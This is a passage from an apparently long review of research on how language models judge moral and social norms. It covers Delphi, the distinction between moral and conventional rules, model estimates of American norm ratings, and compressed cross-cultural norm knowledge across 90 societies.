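Researchers first asked what general principles Delphi had picked up. Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır (2022), in *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, adapted psychologists' questionnaires for people. One is based on Shweder's theory that moral thought draws on autonomy (rights and freedoms), community (interdependence and hierarchy) and divinity (purity and cleanliness). They turned each of its 44 items into ten prompts. Half asked Delphi whether an action with some feature, such as being socially acceptable, was right or wrong, and half asked whether that feature was relevant to moral judgment.

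Delphi's answers gave the most weight to autonomy, then divinity, then community. On another questionnaire, care and fairness scored highest and loyalty lowest. Fraser and colleagues had expected Delphi to resemble the young, English-speaking North Americans whose judgments it had learned from, and it broadly did. On a third questionnaire, about utilitarian thinking, Delphi agreed with every scenario about treating all people's welfare equally and with none in which harming someone serves a greater good.

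On part of the questionnaire about care and loyalty, Delphi agreed with every statement and rejected almost every direct negation, which left nothing to compare. The team therefore scored how consistently it rejected softened opposites, such as being "rarely" proud of one's country. These scores partly measure how Delphi handles words like "rarely" and "sometimes". The study, now mainly of historical interest, produced a profile of priorities but didn't test whether Delphi could distinguish a moral rule from a convention.

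In a later experiment, *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024) had people compare evaluations of moral and conventional breaches written by humans and by a computer. The researchers, not the computer, decided which breaches were moral, such as punching a boy in the face, and which were conventional, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. Readers slightly preferred the computer's evaluations of conventional breaches and preferred its evaluations of moral ones by more, with median scores of −0.40 and −0.90 on a scale from −5 to +5, where negative scores favour the computer. A computer could explain well why a T-shirt is wrong at a funeral without knowing that the family could have allowed it.

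The most direct evidence comes from Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*. They wrote pairs of short phrases that differ by a word or so. In a moral pair, someone comforts or mocks a crying child. In an etiquette pair, a guest greets or avoids the host on arriving at a party, and in a prudential pair, a camper inspects or forgets the tent before a first trip. Five people who didn't know the intended categories rated the pairs. The team kept 227 pairs, including 80 moral, 37 prudential and 22 etiquette pairs. The rest covered taste, evidence and plain description. The team gave the pairs to 14 openly available models with 1 billion to 14 billion parameters. Delphi's size is within that range, but the leading models of 2026 are much larger.

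To test whether the models could identify the kind of rule, the team gave them five worked examples and then had them complete "is a matter of" after each phrase. Every model gave the raters' answer the highest probability between 81% and 92% of the time, compared with about 20% for random guessing among the five standards. This suggests that fairly small models can usually distinguish among rude, reckless and cruel behavior.

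This knowledge had little effect on the models' verdicts. Liga and colleagues tested attention heads, the components of a model that bring in information from earlier words. They ran a model on the worse phrase of a pair, replaced one head's output with its output from a run on the better phrase, and measured how far the verdict moved. In each model they had already identified ten heads that strongly affect moral verdicts. These ten accounted for about the same share of the effect on moral pairs as on pairs about other norms, with a ratio of 1.00 when the prompt contained the word "morally" and 0.90 when it didn't. Removing the ten heads' output reduced the model's preference for the better phrase by a fifth to a quarter for both kinds of pair.

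The team also removed the internal signal that marks a pair as moral from the eight models where they could read it. In seven of them, the preference for the better version of a moral pair weakened by only 2% to 11%. The models appear to use largely the same parts to rate a theft and a rude remark as bad, and to store the difference between the two separately, where it has little effect on the rating.

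In the dispute over Delphi, a one-word answer such as "bad" is therefore poor evidence that a model can't distinguish health from morality, because nobody asked it to. The remedy may be simple, since a second question could show which kind of rule is involved. The models' answers also often gave more weight to harming others than to the same harm to oneself, which is roughly the difference between pouring soy milk for an allergic guest and drinking it despite one's own allergy.

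Dietary rules would be harder, though. The team discarded 15 pairs because a second standard seemed as relevant as the intended one. That was sensible for their purpose, but such a filter removes rules like the one about coffee, which is both religious and medical. Their categories also did not include religion.

*Value Entanglement* (2026) reports that some language models conflate different kinds of good. It examines this with sentences that vary in both morality and grammar, which is a matter of convention. People clearly distinguish the two. They gave a badly garbled sentence about sheltering refugees 5.83 for morality and −4.66 for grammar. Adding errors to a sentence about watching television instead of going to an optional work event lowered its average grammar rating from 8.76 to −7.07, while its moral rating stayed close to zero.

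None of these experiments asks a model Turiel's own questions about authority and place. Studies that ask recent models both questions are hard to find, which is surprising given how little they would cost to run. Food would be a good subject for them. A model that has learned the differences should accept that a host can let guests eat with their fingers at her own table but can't make soy safe for an allergic guest. It should also accept that the coffee rule still applies to a Latter-day Saint abroad but not to the stranger beside him. The model's answers should be compared with people's answers to the same questions rather than with Turiel's theory, because people don't always answer as he predicted.

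### Describing a norm or prescribing one

Jiang and colleagues call Delphi descriptive because it predicts what people would say. Talat and colleagues disagree, arguing that a moral judgment is by nature a claim about how things ought to be, so a system that produces such judgments creates and reinforces norms in any context, whatever its makers intended.

They contrast Delphi with an opinion survey, in which psychologists and sociologists ask members of a population what they think and report the answers. A model trained on people's judgments could at best reproduce the spread of answers that a poll of the same people would have given at the time. If that is the aim, the model is a new way of measuring opinion, and its makers should justify it by comparing it with surveys, ethnographies and behavioural experiments. Delphi's accuracy figures don't supply that comparison, because they are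 based on the judgments of crowdworkers much like those who provided its training data.

A survey report normally states who was asked and how many people gave each answer. Delphi's answer "It's rude" leaves out both, so the reader can't tell a near-unanimous judgment from a narrow majority.

In *A Word on Machine Ethics*, an earlier version of the critique, Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021) claim that the work on Delphi shifts from describing moral views to prescribing them. Three of Delphi's authors had marked some of its printed answers as "approximately correct", including the advice that pregnant women shouldn't drink coffee. The label could mean only that most people would agree with the answer, but the opinion of three researchers is weak evidence of that, and a pollster would not grade respondents' views this way.

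Jiang and colleagues are more guarded in the 2025 paper, writing that they release the judgments without necessarily endorsing them and that Delphi is not ready to guide anyone's everyday decisions. But they also describe using Delphi to choose the most morally positive of the candidate sentences as another model wrote short stories. A team that included three of Delphi's makers had also used it to steer agents in a text-based game away from harmful actions. Delphi's predictions determine what happens next in both cases, so it is hard to see how they could still be only descriptions.

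Whether such an output prescribes depends on the context. A meat-eater at a dinner party may tell a vegetarian friend, "You shouldn't eat that, there's bacon in it." She is reporting what her friend's rule requires without holding the rule herself. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz called such statements detached. Delphi's "You shouldn't", about a Mormon drinking coffee, makes good sense as a detached statement, but it doesn't specify whose rule it applies, which the listener needs to know.

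More recent research has started to separate the questions. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) gives models a situation in which an observer could report someone, and asks whether it is right to report them, whether people actually do, and whether the model would. Researchers could do the same for coffee by asking what the Church teaches, what its members do and what the model would advise.

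How much a poll can settle depends on the kind of rule. It can settle nearly everything about etiquette, because a convention holds only as long as the group keeps to it. If almost all Americans think wearing orange to a funeral is rude, then it is rude at an ordinary American funeral. A poll can't establish whether soy milk will harm a particular guest. A poll of the general public is also a poor guide to what Latter-day Saints may drink, since even careful critics mistakenly thought the rule was about caffeine. The objection from Talat and colleagues is strongest on moral questions, because people revise their morals by arguing with the majority, and an average of current opinions leaves out those arguments.

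## How closely models match the norms of one society

Talat and colleagues wanted anyone who models people's judgments to check the model against surveys. Researchers have now done this for everyday norms in the United States, and recent models do well. Earlier tests mostly used questions with fixed answers. Yuan (2024), for example, drew 12,383 questions about 402 social skills from the school curriculum, and chatbots of the GPT-3.5 generation scored only slightly below people. But questions with fixed answers can't show whether a model distinguishes slightly odd behavior from outrageous behavior.

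*AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, by Pontus Strimling and three colleagues in Sweden, used appropriateness ratings instead. The researchers paired 37 behaviours, such as singing, flirting and blowing one's nose, with 15 situations, such as a bus, a church and a job interview, to make 555 scenarios. In January 2023, 555 Americans (the same number by coincidence) each rated 50 of the scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate).

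The team asked each model to imagine that people from the United States had rated a scenario, and to estimate their average rating to two decimals without comment. The prompt included a note that "writing on a bus" means writing while riding the bus, not on its surface. The team asked about every scenario five times and averaged the answers. None of the scenarios involves clothes, a funeral or what to serve a guest, so the study is only indirect evidence about the orange shirt and the glass of milk.

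### Measuring the distance from the average

The main measure is the mean absolute error, which is the average size of the difference between the model's estimate and the average human rating for each scenario. Each participant also gets an error score, calculated the same way from their own ratings. The model is then judged by how many participants have a larger error than it does.

Here is an invented example with four people and two scenarios.

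| | Singing on a bus | Reading in the park | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 1 | 9 | (2 + 1) / 2 = 1.5 |
| Ben | 2 | 9 | (1 + 1) / 2 = 1.0 |
| Carla | 4 | 8 | (1 + 0) / 2 = 0.5 |
| David | 5 | 6 | (2 + 2) / 2 = 2.0 |
| Average of the four | 3 | 8 | |
| Model | 3.4 | 7.7 | (0.4 + 0.3) / 2 = 0.35 |

The model's error is smaller than those of all four people, so it beats 100% of them. If it had estimated 7.2 for reading in the park, its error would have been 0.6 and Carla would have beaten it.

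Participants rated different sets of scenarios, and some sets may have been harder than others. The team therefore repeated the comparison using only the scenarios that each participant had rated, and the results barely changed. Participants could also give only whole numbers, which put them at a small disadvantage when the average was a number such as 4.57. To remove this disadvantage, the team rounded the models' estimates and scored them again.

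| Model | Participants beaten | Participants beaten after rounding | Error | Error after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 100% | 99.6% | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.5% | 98.7% | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 97.8% | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 98.0% | 96.0% | 0.87 | 0.95 |

The paper's summary gives the unrounded figure for GPT-4.5 but rounded figures for the other three models, which makes the gap between GPT-4.5 and the others look slightly larger than it is. After rounding, two of the 555 participants did better than GPT-4.5.

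GPT-5 came second to last here but had the highest correlation with the human averages. Its estimates accounted for 91% of the variation between scenarios, against 89% for GPT-4.5 and 82% for Claude Sonnet 4. The two rankings can differ because correlation isn't affected by a constant error. A model that rated everything one point too high would have a perfect correlation and an error of 1. GPT-5 was better at telling which scenarios people find more acceptable, while GPT-4.5 was better at estimating the ratings themselves. Claude's estimates clustered around a few values, such as 4.25 and 7.85, which must have made them less precise.

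### Opinions and predictions

In the invented example, the survey asked Anna for her own rating of singing on a bus, and she accurately reported that she thinks it is awful. The model was asked to predict the average rating. Where people differ, anyone with a definite opinion will miss the average, and the participants who score best are those whose opinions happen to be typical on every subject.

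The typical standard error of a scenario's average in the survey was 0.32, with about 40 ratings per scenario, which implies that individual ratings had a standard deviation of around 2 points. If the ratings follow a bell curve, an ordinary participant's rating would be about 1.5 points from the average, however well they knew the norm. Even a perfect predictor would have an error of about 0.25 points, because the averages come from a limited number of people. GPT-4.5's error of 0.68 is much closer to the perfect predictor's than to the ordinary participant's.

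Strimling and colleagues knew the tasks differed and defended the comparison. In their view, people who rate appropriateness are mostly reporting a shared standard as they see it, and only partly a personal preference. This is plausible for belching at a job interview but less so for singing on a bus, where Anna may know that other passengers mind less than she does. Ratings alone can't show whether people disagree because their tastes differ or because they have different ideas of what everyone else thinks.

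Olle Häggström (2025), in *LLM knowledge of social norms*, sees the test as rigged in favour of people, because what people typically say defines the right answer. That is true of people as a group, but it barely helps a single participant, whose rating is one of about 40 used to set that answer. The models had a bigger advantage because, unlike the participants, they were told what to predict. Häggström also warns against confusing knowledge of norms with an inclination to follow them, and the study measured only knowledge.

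*Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms*, a 2026 follow-up by the same four researchers, removed much of the mismatch by asking 320 people to estimate the American averages for the 555 scenarios. The six models tested clearly outperformed the average person, so the models' lead in the first study was not just a result of comparing predictions with opinions.

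When asked for a population average, however, people often gave an extreme answer, as if the behaviour were simply right or wrong. Suppose the true average for some behaviour is 3.5, because a good many people don't mind it. Someone who answers 0 has an error of 3.5 points but may still know how to behave. The test measures the ability to estimate how widely and strongly people disapprove, which matters more for polling than for knowing how to behave on a bus.

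Strimling and colleagues conclude from the first study that a detailed picture of social norms can come from the statistics of language alone, without a body or a social life. They seem right that a body and a social life aren't needed. "Language alone" is harder to defend if it means learning to predict text, because the models they tested are assistants, which are also trained on human preferences, and those preferences contain a good deal of information about manners. Separating the two sources would require running the same test on a model before and after its assistant training.

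### Pooling models and pooling people

Averaging several estimates reduces error only to the extent that the errors differ. Suppose there are *n* estimators with errors of the same typical size, σ, and that the correlation between any two of them is ρ. The variance of the error in their average is then

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ) / n).

If the errors are unrelated, ρ is 0 and the typical error shrinks with the square root of *n*, so four estimators halve it and a hundred cut it to a tenth. If ρ is above 0, adding estimators does not reduce the first term.

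In the 2025 study, the correlations between models' errors ranged from 0.29 (GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4) to 0.60 (GPT-4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) and averaged about 0.49. At that average correlation, averaging four models would cut the typical error by roughly a fifth, and averaging any number of them would cut it by at most about 30%. The follow-up found that pooling models improved the estimates very little. Asking one model repeatedly would not help much either, because its errors were similar from one run to the next.

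Models probably make similar errors because developers train them on much the same text, so they interpret a short phrase in the same way and share the same gaps. People's errors have more individual causes. One person has never been to a football game, and another can't stand singing anywhere. Averaging people's estimates largely cancelled these errors and greatly improved accuracy. Even extreme answers can contribute to a useful average. If 60% of people answer 0 and 40% answer 9, the average is 3.6, a moderate rating that none of them gave.

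Combining models with people worked best, because the two groups make different mistakes. Suppose that on one scenario the models are 2 points too high and the crowd is 1 point too low, while on another the models are half a point too low and the crowd is 1.5 points too high. Each group has a mean absolute error of 1.25 points, but the average of their ratings is only half a point too high on both scenarios.

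Mixed groups of doctors and models also made better diagnoses than either alone in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (2025). But mixing doesn't guarantee a gain. In *Wisdom from Diversity*, Abels and Lenaerts (2025) studied another task, where models' errors were far more alike (a correlation of about 0.86). Majority voting raised people's accuracy from 55% to 61% and models' from 61% to 65%. Mixed crowds that averaged everyone's answers scored between the human and model crowds, so the method of combining answers matters.

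Such hybrids have limited practical use for social norms. Anyone who can ask a few hundred Americans about a scenario can use their ratings without a model. A hybrid makes sense when only a handful of people are available.

### The scenarios that models misjudge

The table shows the ten scenarios on which GPT-4.5 did worst, with the errors of all four models. A minus sign means the model rated the behaviour as less acceptable than people did.

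| Scenario | Human average | GPT-4.5 | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waving to a friend in one's own room | 7.72 | −4.70 | 1.13 | 0.13 | 0.70 |
| Reading in church | 6.43 | −3.70 | 1.62 | −4.08 | −1.51 |
| Running at a football game | 4.55 | 3.22 | 1.14 | 3.30 | 1.97 |
| Reading on a downtown sidewalk | 4.45 | 3.19 | 2.22 | −1.20 | 3.07 |
| Running in one's own room | 5.15 | 2.88 | 1.99 | 2.70 | 1.07 |
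| Kissing at the movies | 4.57 | 2.84 | 2.96 | 2.18 | 1.54 |
| Mumbling at the movies | 4.00 | −2.73 | −2.08 | −2.75 | −2.96 |
| Reading in class | 7.89 | −2.60 | −0.19 | −5.74 | −4.86 |
| Drinking water at a job interview | 5.39 | 2.46 | 2.89 | 1.46 | 1.96 |
| Writing at a job interview | 4.94 | 2.44 | 2.51 | −3.69 | 3.06 |

The other three models erred in the same direction as GPT-4.5 in 24 of 30 cases. Because the list was based on GPT-4.5's mistakes, the other models may have made worse ones on items not listed. None of them shared GPT-4.5's largest listed error, which was about waving.

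Several of the phrases don't specify what the person is doing. Reading in church could mean following a hymn or reading a novel, and reading in class could mean reading the set text or a magazine. People apparently assumed the appropriate activity in each case. Strimling and colleagues suggest that the models treated reading in church as a private activity that disturbs the service. If so, the models misinterpreted the act rather than the norm, much as Delphi did when it classified stealing a base as wrong. Running at a football game and writing at a job interview are similarly ambiguous.

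Kissing at the movies is harder to explain this way, since everyone knows what it involves. All four models rated it too acceptable. Strimling and colleagues suspect that films and novels romanticise it and seldom mention the people sitting behind the couple, which would be a case of reporting bias. Every model rated mumbling at the movies between 1 and 2, while the human average was 4. The team's explanation is that "mumble" usually has a negative connotation, although mumbling is the considerate way to talk in a cinema. Delphi's error about the ugly bear looks similar, but these errors are far milder. The researchers offer these explanations as speculation, and rewording the scenarios would be an easy way to test them.

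In seven of the ten scenarios, Americans' average rating was between 4 and 5.4, near the middle of the scale, while GPT-4.5's estimate was above 7 or below 1.5. For example, people rated drinking water at a job interview 5.39 on average, and GPT-4.5 estimated 7.85. In these cases GPT-4.5 predicted a clear norm where Americans were either lukewarm or divided, and the averages don't show which.

### What a national average leaves out

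A model that predicts a country's average answer may still be wrong about many of its people. Ratto (2026), in *When LLMs Speak for Groups*, asked three leading models to answer as members of particular groups, defined by traits such as age, income and education, and compared the answers with ten surveys from the United States and Canada. The models' answers for a group were less accurate than the survey's overall average, used for every group. They were also less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities. The surveys covered topics such as health, crime and employment, not manners.

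In *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?*, Galarnyk, Shah and colleagues compared 11 models with 100 people on rules of thumb like those behind Delphi. They found the models closer to younger and higher-income people. This result is tentative, because dividing 100 people by age and income leaves small groups. If it holds, it would matter at a funeral, where the family who could be hurt may be old, poor or both.

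The wording of a scenario can also affect the match. In *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) slightly reworded 30 moral scenarios from earlier research and found that models' ratings then resembled people's significantly less, though the size of the drop varied between models. Strimling and colleagues used a single bare phrase for each scenario, so their results can't show how well the match would hold with different wording or added context. Their results also don't carry over to other countries, since Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, found that newer models estimate differences between societies at less than half their measured size.

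### Choosing what to do in a difficult situation

Ratings of single acts don't cover the common social problem of choosing among several possible acts. Employers use situational judgment tests to measure this skill. In *Large language models can outperform humans in social situational judgments* (2024), Mittelstädt, Maier and colleagues gave one such test to five chatbots. For each of 12 situations at work, the chatbots had to pick the best and worst of four responses. In one situation, two team members are arguing over how to do a shared task. The options are to bring in a colleague as mediator, postpone the discussion, talk the other person into giving in, or insist on one's own solution.

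The test's makers based the answers on ratings from 109 experts, most of whom had long experience in team development. A correct choice earns one point, and picking the best response as worst, or the reverse, loses one, so scores range from −24 to +24. The answer key was not public, so the chatbots had probably not seen it. The researchers compared the chatbots with 276 applicants for pilot training, who took the test as part of their selection and so had good reason to try hard.

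| | Average score | Consistency over ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.4 | 0.93 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 17.5 | 0.81 |
| You.com's assistant | 16.8 | 0.79 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-4o) | 14.5 | 0.86 |
| Pilot applicants | 14.2 | |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 13.9 | 0.75 |

The first three did significantly better than the applicants, and the other two did about as well as them. Unlike the participants in the first rating study, the applicants had the same task as the chatbots. However, the test is rather rough, because it has only 12 situations and people's answers to different items agree only modestly with one another.

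The consistency figure is Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 when a chatbot chooses the same responses in every run and 0 when its choices agree no more than chance. All five chatbots were fairly but not completely consistent. Gemini and You.com's assistant sometimes chose the same response as the best in one run and the worst in another. Someone who asks for advice only once cannot notice this, and Mittelstädt and colleagues suggest asking the same question several times.

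In the ninth situation, none of the five chatbots identified the best response in any of its ten runs, although 59% of the applicants did. Every chatbot identified the worst response every time. The chatbots' ratings of how effective each response would be also mostly agreed more closely with one another's (correlations of 0.81 to 0.98) than with the experts' (0.78 to 0.87), partly because Copilot, ChatGPT and probably You.com's assistant all ran on versions of GPT-4.

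These chatbots are two years old, and later results are similar. In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) found that six models averaged 81% on five emotional intelligence tests, compared with 56% for the people in the tests' original validation studies.

A high score on the teamwork test means agreement with Western experts, and the chatbots took the test in German. In *AI chatbots outperform humans in evaluating social situations, study finds* (Dolan, 2024), Mittelstädt says that the best response can vary considerably between cultures and that he would like to see how models do on tests from elsewhere. A German consultant may think it sensible to call in a mediator, while a colleague in a place where people settle such disagreements in private may find it humiliating.

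## How well models know the differences between 90 societies

A guest dressed all in white would look out of place at most American funerals. In China, white is the traditional colour of mourning, and mourners avoid red because it is worn at weddings. Mourners in Korea and Japan also traditionally wore white, although black is now usual in Japan. According to RISD Museum's *Asia in Black and White*, black kimono were very fashionable in the 18th and 19th centuries, and people did not regard them as mourning dress. A model that has learned only that mourners wear black will give wrong answers about other countries, as Delphi did when it applied an American rule to eating with the left hand in India.

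Most published results on how models handle mourning customs are single examples. The test item closest to the orange shirt example comes from *CultureConverse* (2026), a set of simulated conversations for testing assistants in East and Southeast Asia. In it, a young Chinese woman in Singapore has to fit her family's rites after a death around her night shifts, and an assistant fails if it recommends bright colours or loud music during mourning.

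*MCEval* (2025) includes two cases about chrysanthemums, which express respect and mourning in China. A bright bouquet of them is therefore wrong for a teacher on Teacher's Day but right for a dead relative at the Qingming festival, when families visit graves. Llama-3.3-70B got both cases wrong. DeepSeek-V3 correctly rejected the gift to the teacher but also rejected the offering to the dead, so testing it only on the first case would have wrongly suggested that it knew the custom.

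*Multimodal Cultural Safety* (2025) counts it as a failure that GPT-4o helped a user shop for black clothes for a costume party in Japan, on the grounds that the Japanese keep funeral attire for mourning. But the user asked for black clothes, not funeral clothes, and the fashionable black kimono show that the two differ. The test may have applied a cruder version of the rule than the model did.

In *Cross-Lingual Response Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026), Claude answered a question in six languages about how to honour an elderly relative who has died. The emphasis changed with the language. The Romanian replies put the dead person's faith first and dealt early with telling neighbours and colleagues, while the German ones began with personal memories. But no reply explicitly mentioned Romanian Orthodox customs such as *coliva*, a dish of sweetened boiled wheat that families share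 at memorials.

### A survey of 150 everyday scenarios

Measuring how well models know cultural differences in general requires ratings of the same behaviours, on the same scale, from many societies, not just a few examples. Eriksson, Strimling, Vartanova and a large network of local collaborators collected such ratings from 25,422 people in 90 societies between July 2023 and May 2024, using 41 translated questionnaires. They reported the results in *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (2025).

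The researchers combined 15 behaviours, such as talking, eating, crying, flirting and cursing, with ten situations, including a library, a job interview, a party and a funeral. Participants rated a random selection of the resulting 150 scenarios on a six-point scale from extremely inappropriate (−2.5) to extremely appropriate (+2.5). Fifteen of the scenarios take place at a funeral, but none concerns clothes. Local ethics committees did not allow questions about kissing in Saudi Arabia and Kuwait, or about flirting in Kuwait.

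These are convenience samples, made up of people the researchers could reach by email, social media or survey companies. In the average society, 70% of the participants were students, and the mean age was 28. Half of the society averages are based on 54 ratings or fewer. Only 15,599 participants passed the attention checks, and the pass rate varied greatly between societies. The main findings still held without the people who failed.

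The samples' averages correlated with those from nationally representative surveys at .85 for belief in God and .73 for freedom of choice in matters such as divorce. The survey is therefore a reasonable guide to which societies are stricter than others, but a weaker guide to the exact rating in any one society.

### Measuring the size and the pattern of differences

In September 2026, Eriksson and colleagues compared the survey with estimates from four models. They distinguished between misjudging how much societies differ and misjudging which ones are strict and which are lenient. A single accuracy score would combine these two errors.

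For a given scenario, let *h* be a society's average rating in the survey and *m* the model's estimate of it. Then

compression = (standard deviation of *m* across societies) / (standard deviation of *h* across societies)

cross-cultural accuracy = correlation between *m* and *h* across societies.

A compression below 1 means the model makes societies look too alike. An accuracy of 1 means its estimates rise and fall exactly in step with the survey, and 0 means no linear relation between them. The researchers calculated both figures for each scenario and averaged each over all 150.

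Here is an invented example with four societies and one scenario, eating on a bus.

| | Survey | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society A | −1.5 | −0.6 | 0.5 |
| Society B | −0.5 | −0.2 | −1.5 |
| Society C | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.5 |
| Society D | 1.5 | 0.6 | −0.5 |
| Compression | | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Cross-cultural accuracy | | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Average error | | 0.6 | 1.5 |

Model 1 puts the societies in the right order but makes the differences between them far too small. Model 2 has exactly the right amount of variation but assigns it to the wrong societies. Model 1 would be much more useful to a traveller. Even a model that answered 0 for every society would do better than Model 2, with an average error of 1.0.

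So we should expect some compression from a sensible forecaster who knows little about the differences, because such a forecaster should keep the estimates close together. If the estimates correlate with the truth at 0.3, for example, the squared errors are smallest when the standard deviation of the estimates is 0.3 times that of the true values.

### What the four models got wrong

Eriksson and colleagues first asked GPT-5 for the average rating in each of the 90 societies, using much the same prompt as in the earlier American study. In April 2026 they publicly registered two predictions based on the results, then tested them on GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. One prediction, that compression would be below 1, held for all three models.

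| Model | Compression | Cross-cultural accuracy | Accuracy corrected for noise | Correlation within a society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.87 |

The differences between societies were less than half as large in all four models' answers as in the survey. The answers also only weakly reflected which societies were stricter. Accuracy was below 0.30 for 49% to 66% of the scenarios, depending on the model.

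The last column gives the correlation across scenarios within each society, averaged over the 90. It is high because people around the world largely agree about everyday behaviour. The survey found that norms vary far more between situations than between societies, so a model that ignored the country and gave the same sensible ratings everywhere would still do well on this measure. For the same reason, we can infer little about the models' knowledge of other places from their high accuracy on American norms.

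In the first two columns, compression is between 0.43 and 0.49, while accuracy is between 0.23 and 0.33. By the forecaster's rule, the models already spread societies further apart than their accuracy justifies on a typical scenario, so stretching the estimates to the right size would tend to make them worse. This comparison is rough because both figures are averages over very different scenarios. The more basic weakness is in the estimated pattern of differences between societies. Eriksson and colleagues leave open whether the models lack the information or the prompts fail to draw it out.

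Flaws in the survey explain only part of the weak result. Its averages contain sampling error, so even a perfect predictor would reach an accuracy of only about 0.90. Correcting for this and for the models' inconsistency raises the scores to between 0.26 and 0.40. The large share of students among the respondents explains even less. When the researchers asked GPT-5 about university students and compared its estimates with the students' ratings, its accuracy was 0.30, up from 0.28 with the general prompt. Compression also stayed below 1 when they asked directly how appropriate the behaviour was, or used a scale from 0 to 100.

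On average, Claude Opus 4.6 came closer to a society's ratings than 82% of the people who lived there, and GPT-5.4 came closer than 46%. These percentages varied widely between societies, from 17% to 99% for Claude and from 2% to 92% for GPT-5.4.

### Why kissing is easier than talking

Some behaviours were much easier than others. GPT-5's average accuracy was 0.62 for kissing, 0.58 for flirting and 0.42 for cursing, but only 0.11 for reading a newspaper and 0.07 for talking. The other models ranked the behaviours in nearly the same order.

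The easy behaviours tended to be ones that people would object to as vulgar. Survey participants were also asked what someone who disapproved of a behaviour would see as its main problem: that it was vulgar, inconsiderate or lacking in sense. Eriksson and colleagues calculated how often people chose "vulgar", and across the 15 behaviours this share correlated at .88 with the models' average accuracy.

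Across individual scenarios, the models predicted differences between societies better the more vulgar people considered the behaviour, even when the researchers held the amount of variation constant (correlations of .48 to .54). They controlled for variation because societies differ more over vulgar behaviours, which could by itself make the pattern easier to find. The researchers had registered this result as their second prediction. They found no similar link for behaviours that people consider inconsiderate, and a slight tendency in the opposite direction for those that lack sense.

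They suggest that people discuss cultural differences over vulgarity more openly in writing, so models have more text to learn from. That would be a form of reporting bias. Guidebook writers warn couples about kissing in public in conservative countries, but hardly anyone writes about whether people there chat on the bus.

Models may instead have learned only to rank countries from conservative to liberal. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* reports that societies that put individual liberty and care above loyalty, authority and purity are more permissive in general, especially about vulgar behaviour, but relatively strict about inconsiderate behaviour. A model that knew only the ranking would therefore do well on kissing, even without having read anything about kissing in particular, because both tendencies make liberal societies more permissive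 of it. The model would do badly on arguing, where the two tendencies conflict.

The statistical evidence is also weaker than one might expect from 150 scenarios. Whether people find something vulgar depends mostly on the behaviour and hardly at all on the situation, so the scenarios amount to only 15 cases. Three of them, kissing, flirting and cursing, score around 0.5 on the vulgarity measure, and the other 12 score 0.20 or less. The link remains when any one behaviour is removed, but it depends on the contrast between these three and the rest. Counting how often a large body of text mentions kissing and talking in connection with particular countries would test the proposed explanation more directly.

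The two explanations give little guidance about funeral dress because they suggest opposite results. Wearing the wrong colour is not usually vulgar, which would make the convention hard for the models. But guidebooks and etiquette columns discuss mourning colours at length, which should make it easier than the convention about reading newspapers on a bus. The study can't settle which explanation holds here, since it has no dress items and reports accuracy by behaviour, without separate figures for the funeral setting.

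### Asking in the local language

An English prompt might fail to bring out what a model has learned from text in other languages. To test this, Eriksson and colleagues repeated 30 scenarios for 16 societies in the languages of the original questionnaires. Accuracy rose by 0.04 to 0.12. The models had understated the differences between societies, and using the original languages removed 22% to 69% of that shortfall.

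More variation did not always mean more knowledge. Claude Opus 4.6 changed most, with compression rising from 0.41 to 0.82, but its accuracy rose only from 0.24 to 0.29. This made it more like Model 2 in the invented example.

The researchers then asked the models about Brazil, China, Germany and Turkey in each of the four countries' languages, to separate the effect of asking about Turkey, for example, from the effect of asking in Turkish. Claude's estimates for the four countries spread further apart even when it answered about all of them in the same non-English language, so part of the added variation did not come from matching a country to its own language. In two of the models, the extra variation followed the real differences somewhat more closely, but the improvement was within its margin of error.

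Comparing Algeria with Saudi Arabia is a cleaner test, because people in both countries answered the same Arabic questionnaire. None of the four models recovered the differences between the two countries. A slope of 1 would mean that a model's estimated differences fully matched the surveyed ones. The slopes were between −0.02 and 0.10 in English and between −0.19 and 0.06 in Arabic. The comparison excludes kissing, on which the models did best, because the Saudi questionnaire left it out. Even so, the result suggests that the models' knowledge of the region is too coarse to distinguish two Arabic-speaking countries about 4,000 kilometres apart.

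### The American default and the problem with blaming development

When Eriksson and colleagues named no society, three of the models gave ratings closest to their own ratings for the United States. Claude's were closest to its ratings for Australia, with the United States a very close second. People who don't say where they are will therefore tend to get answers suited to an English-speaking country.

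This default is closer to how the models portray the United States than to how Americans actually responded. When the 90 societies are ranked by how closely their actual survey ratings match the default, the United States comes only between 4th and 24th, depending on the model.

The models' errors were also smaller in more developed societies. The researchers first removed each society's general tendency to rate everything high or low, then compared the remaining error with the Human Development Index, a United Nations measure that combines income, education and life expectancy. The correlations ranged from −.52 to −.77.

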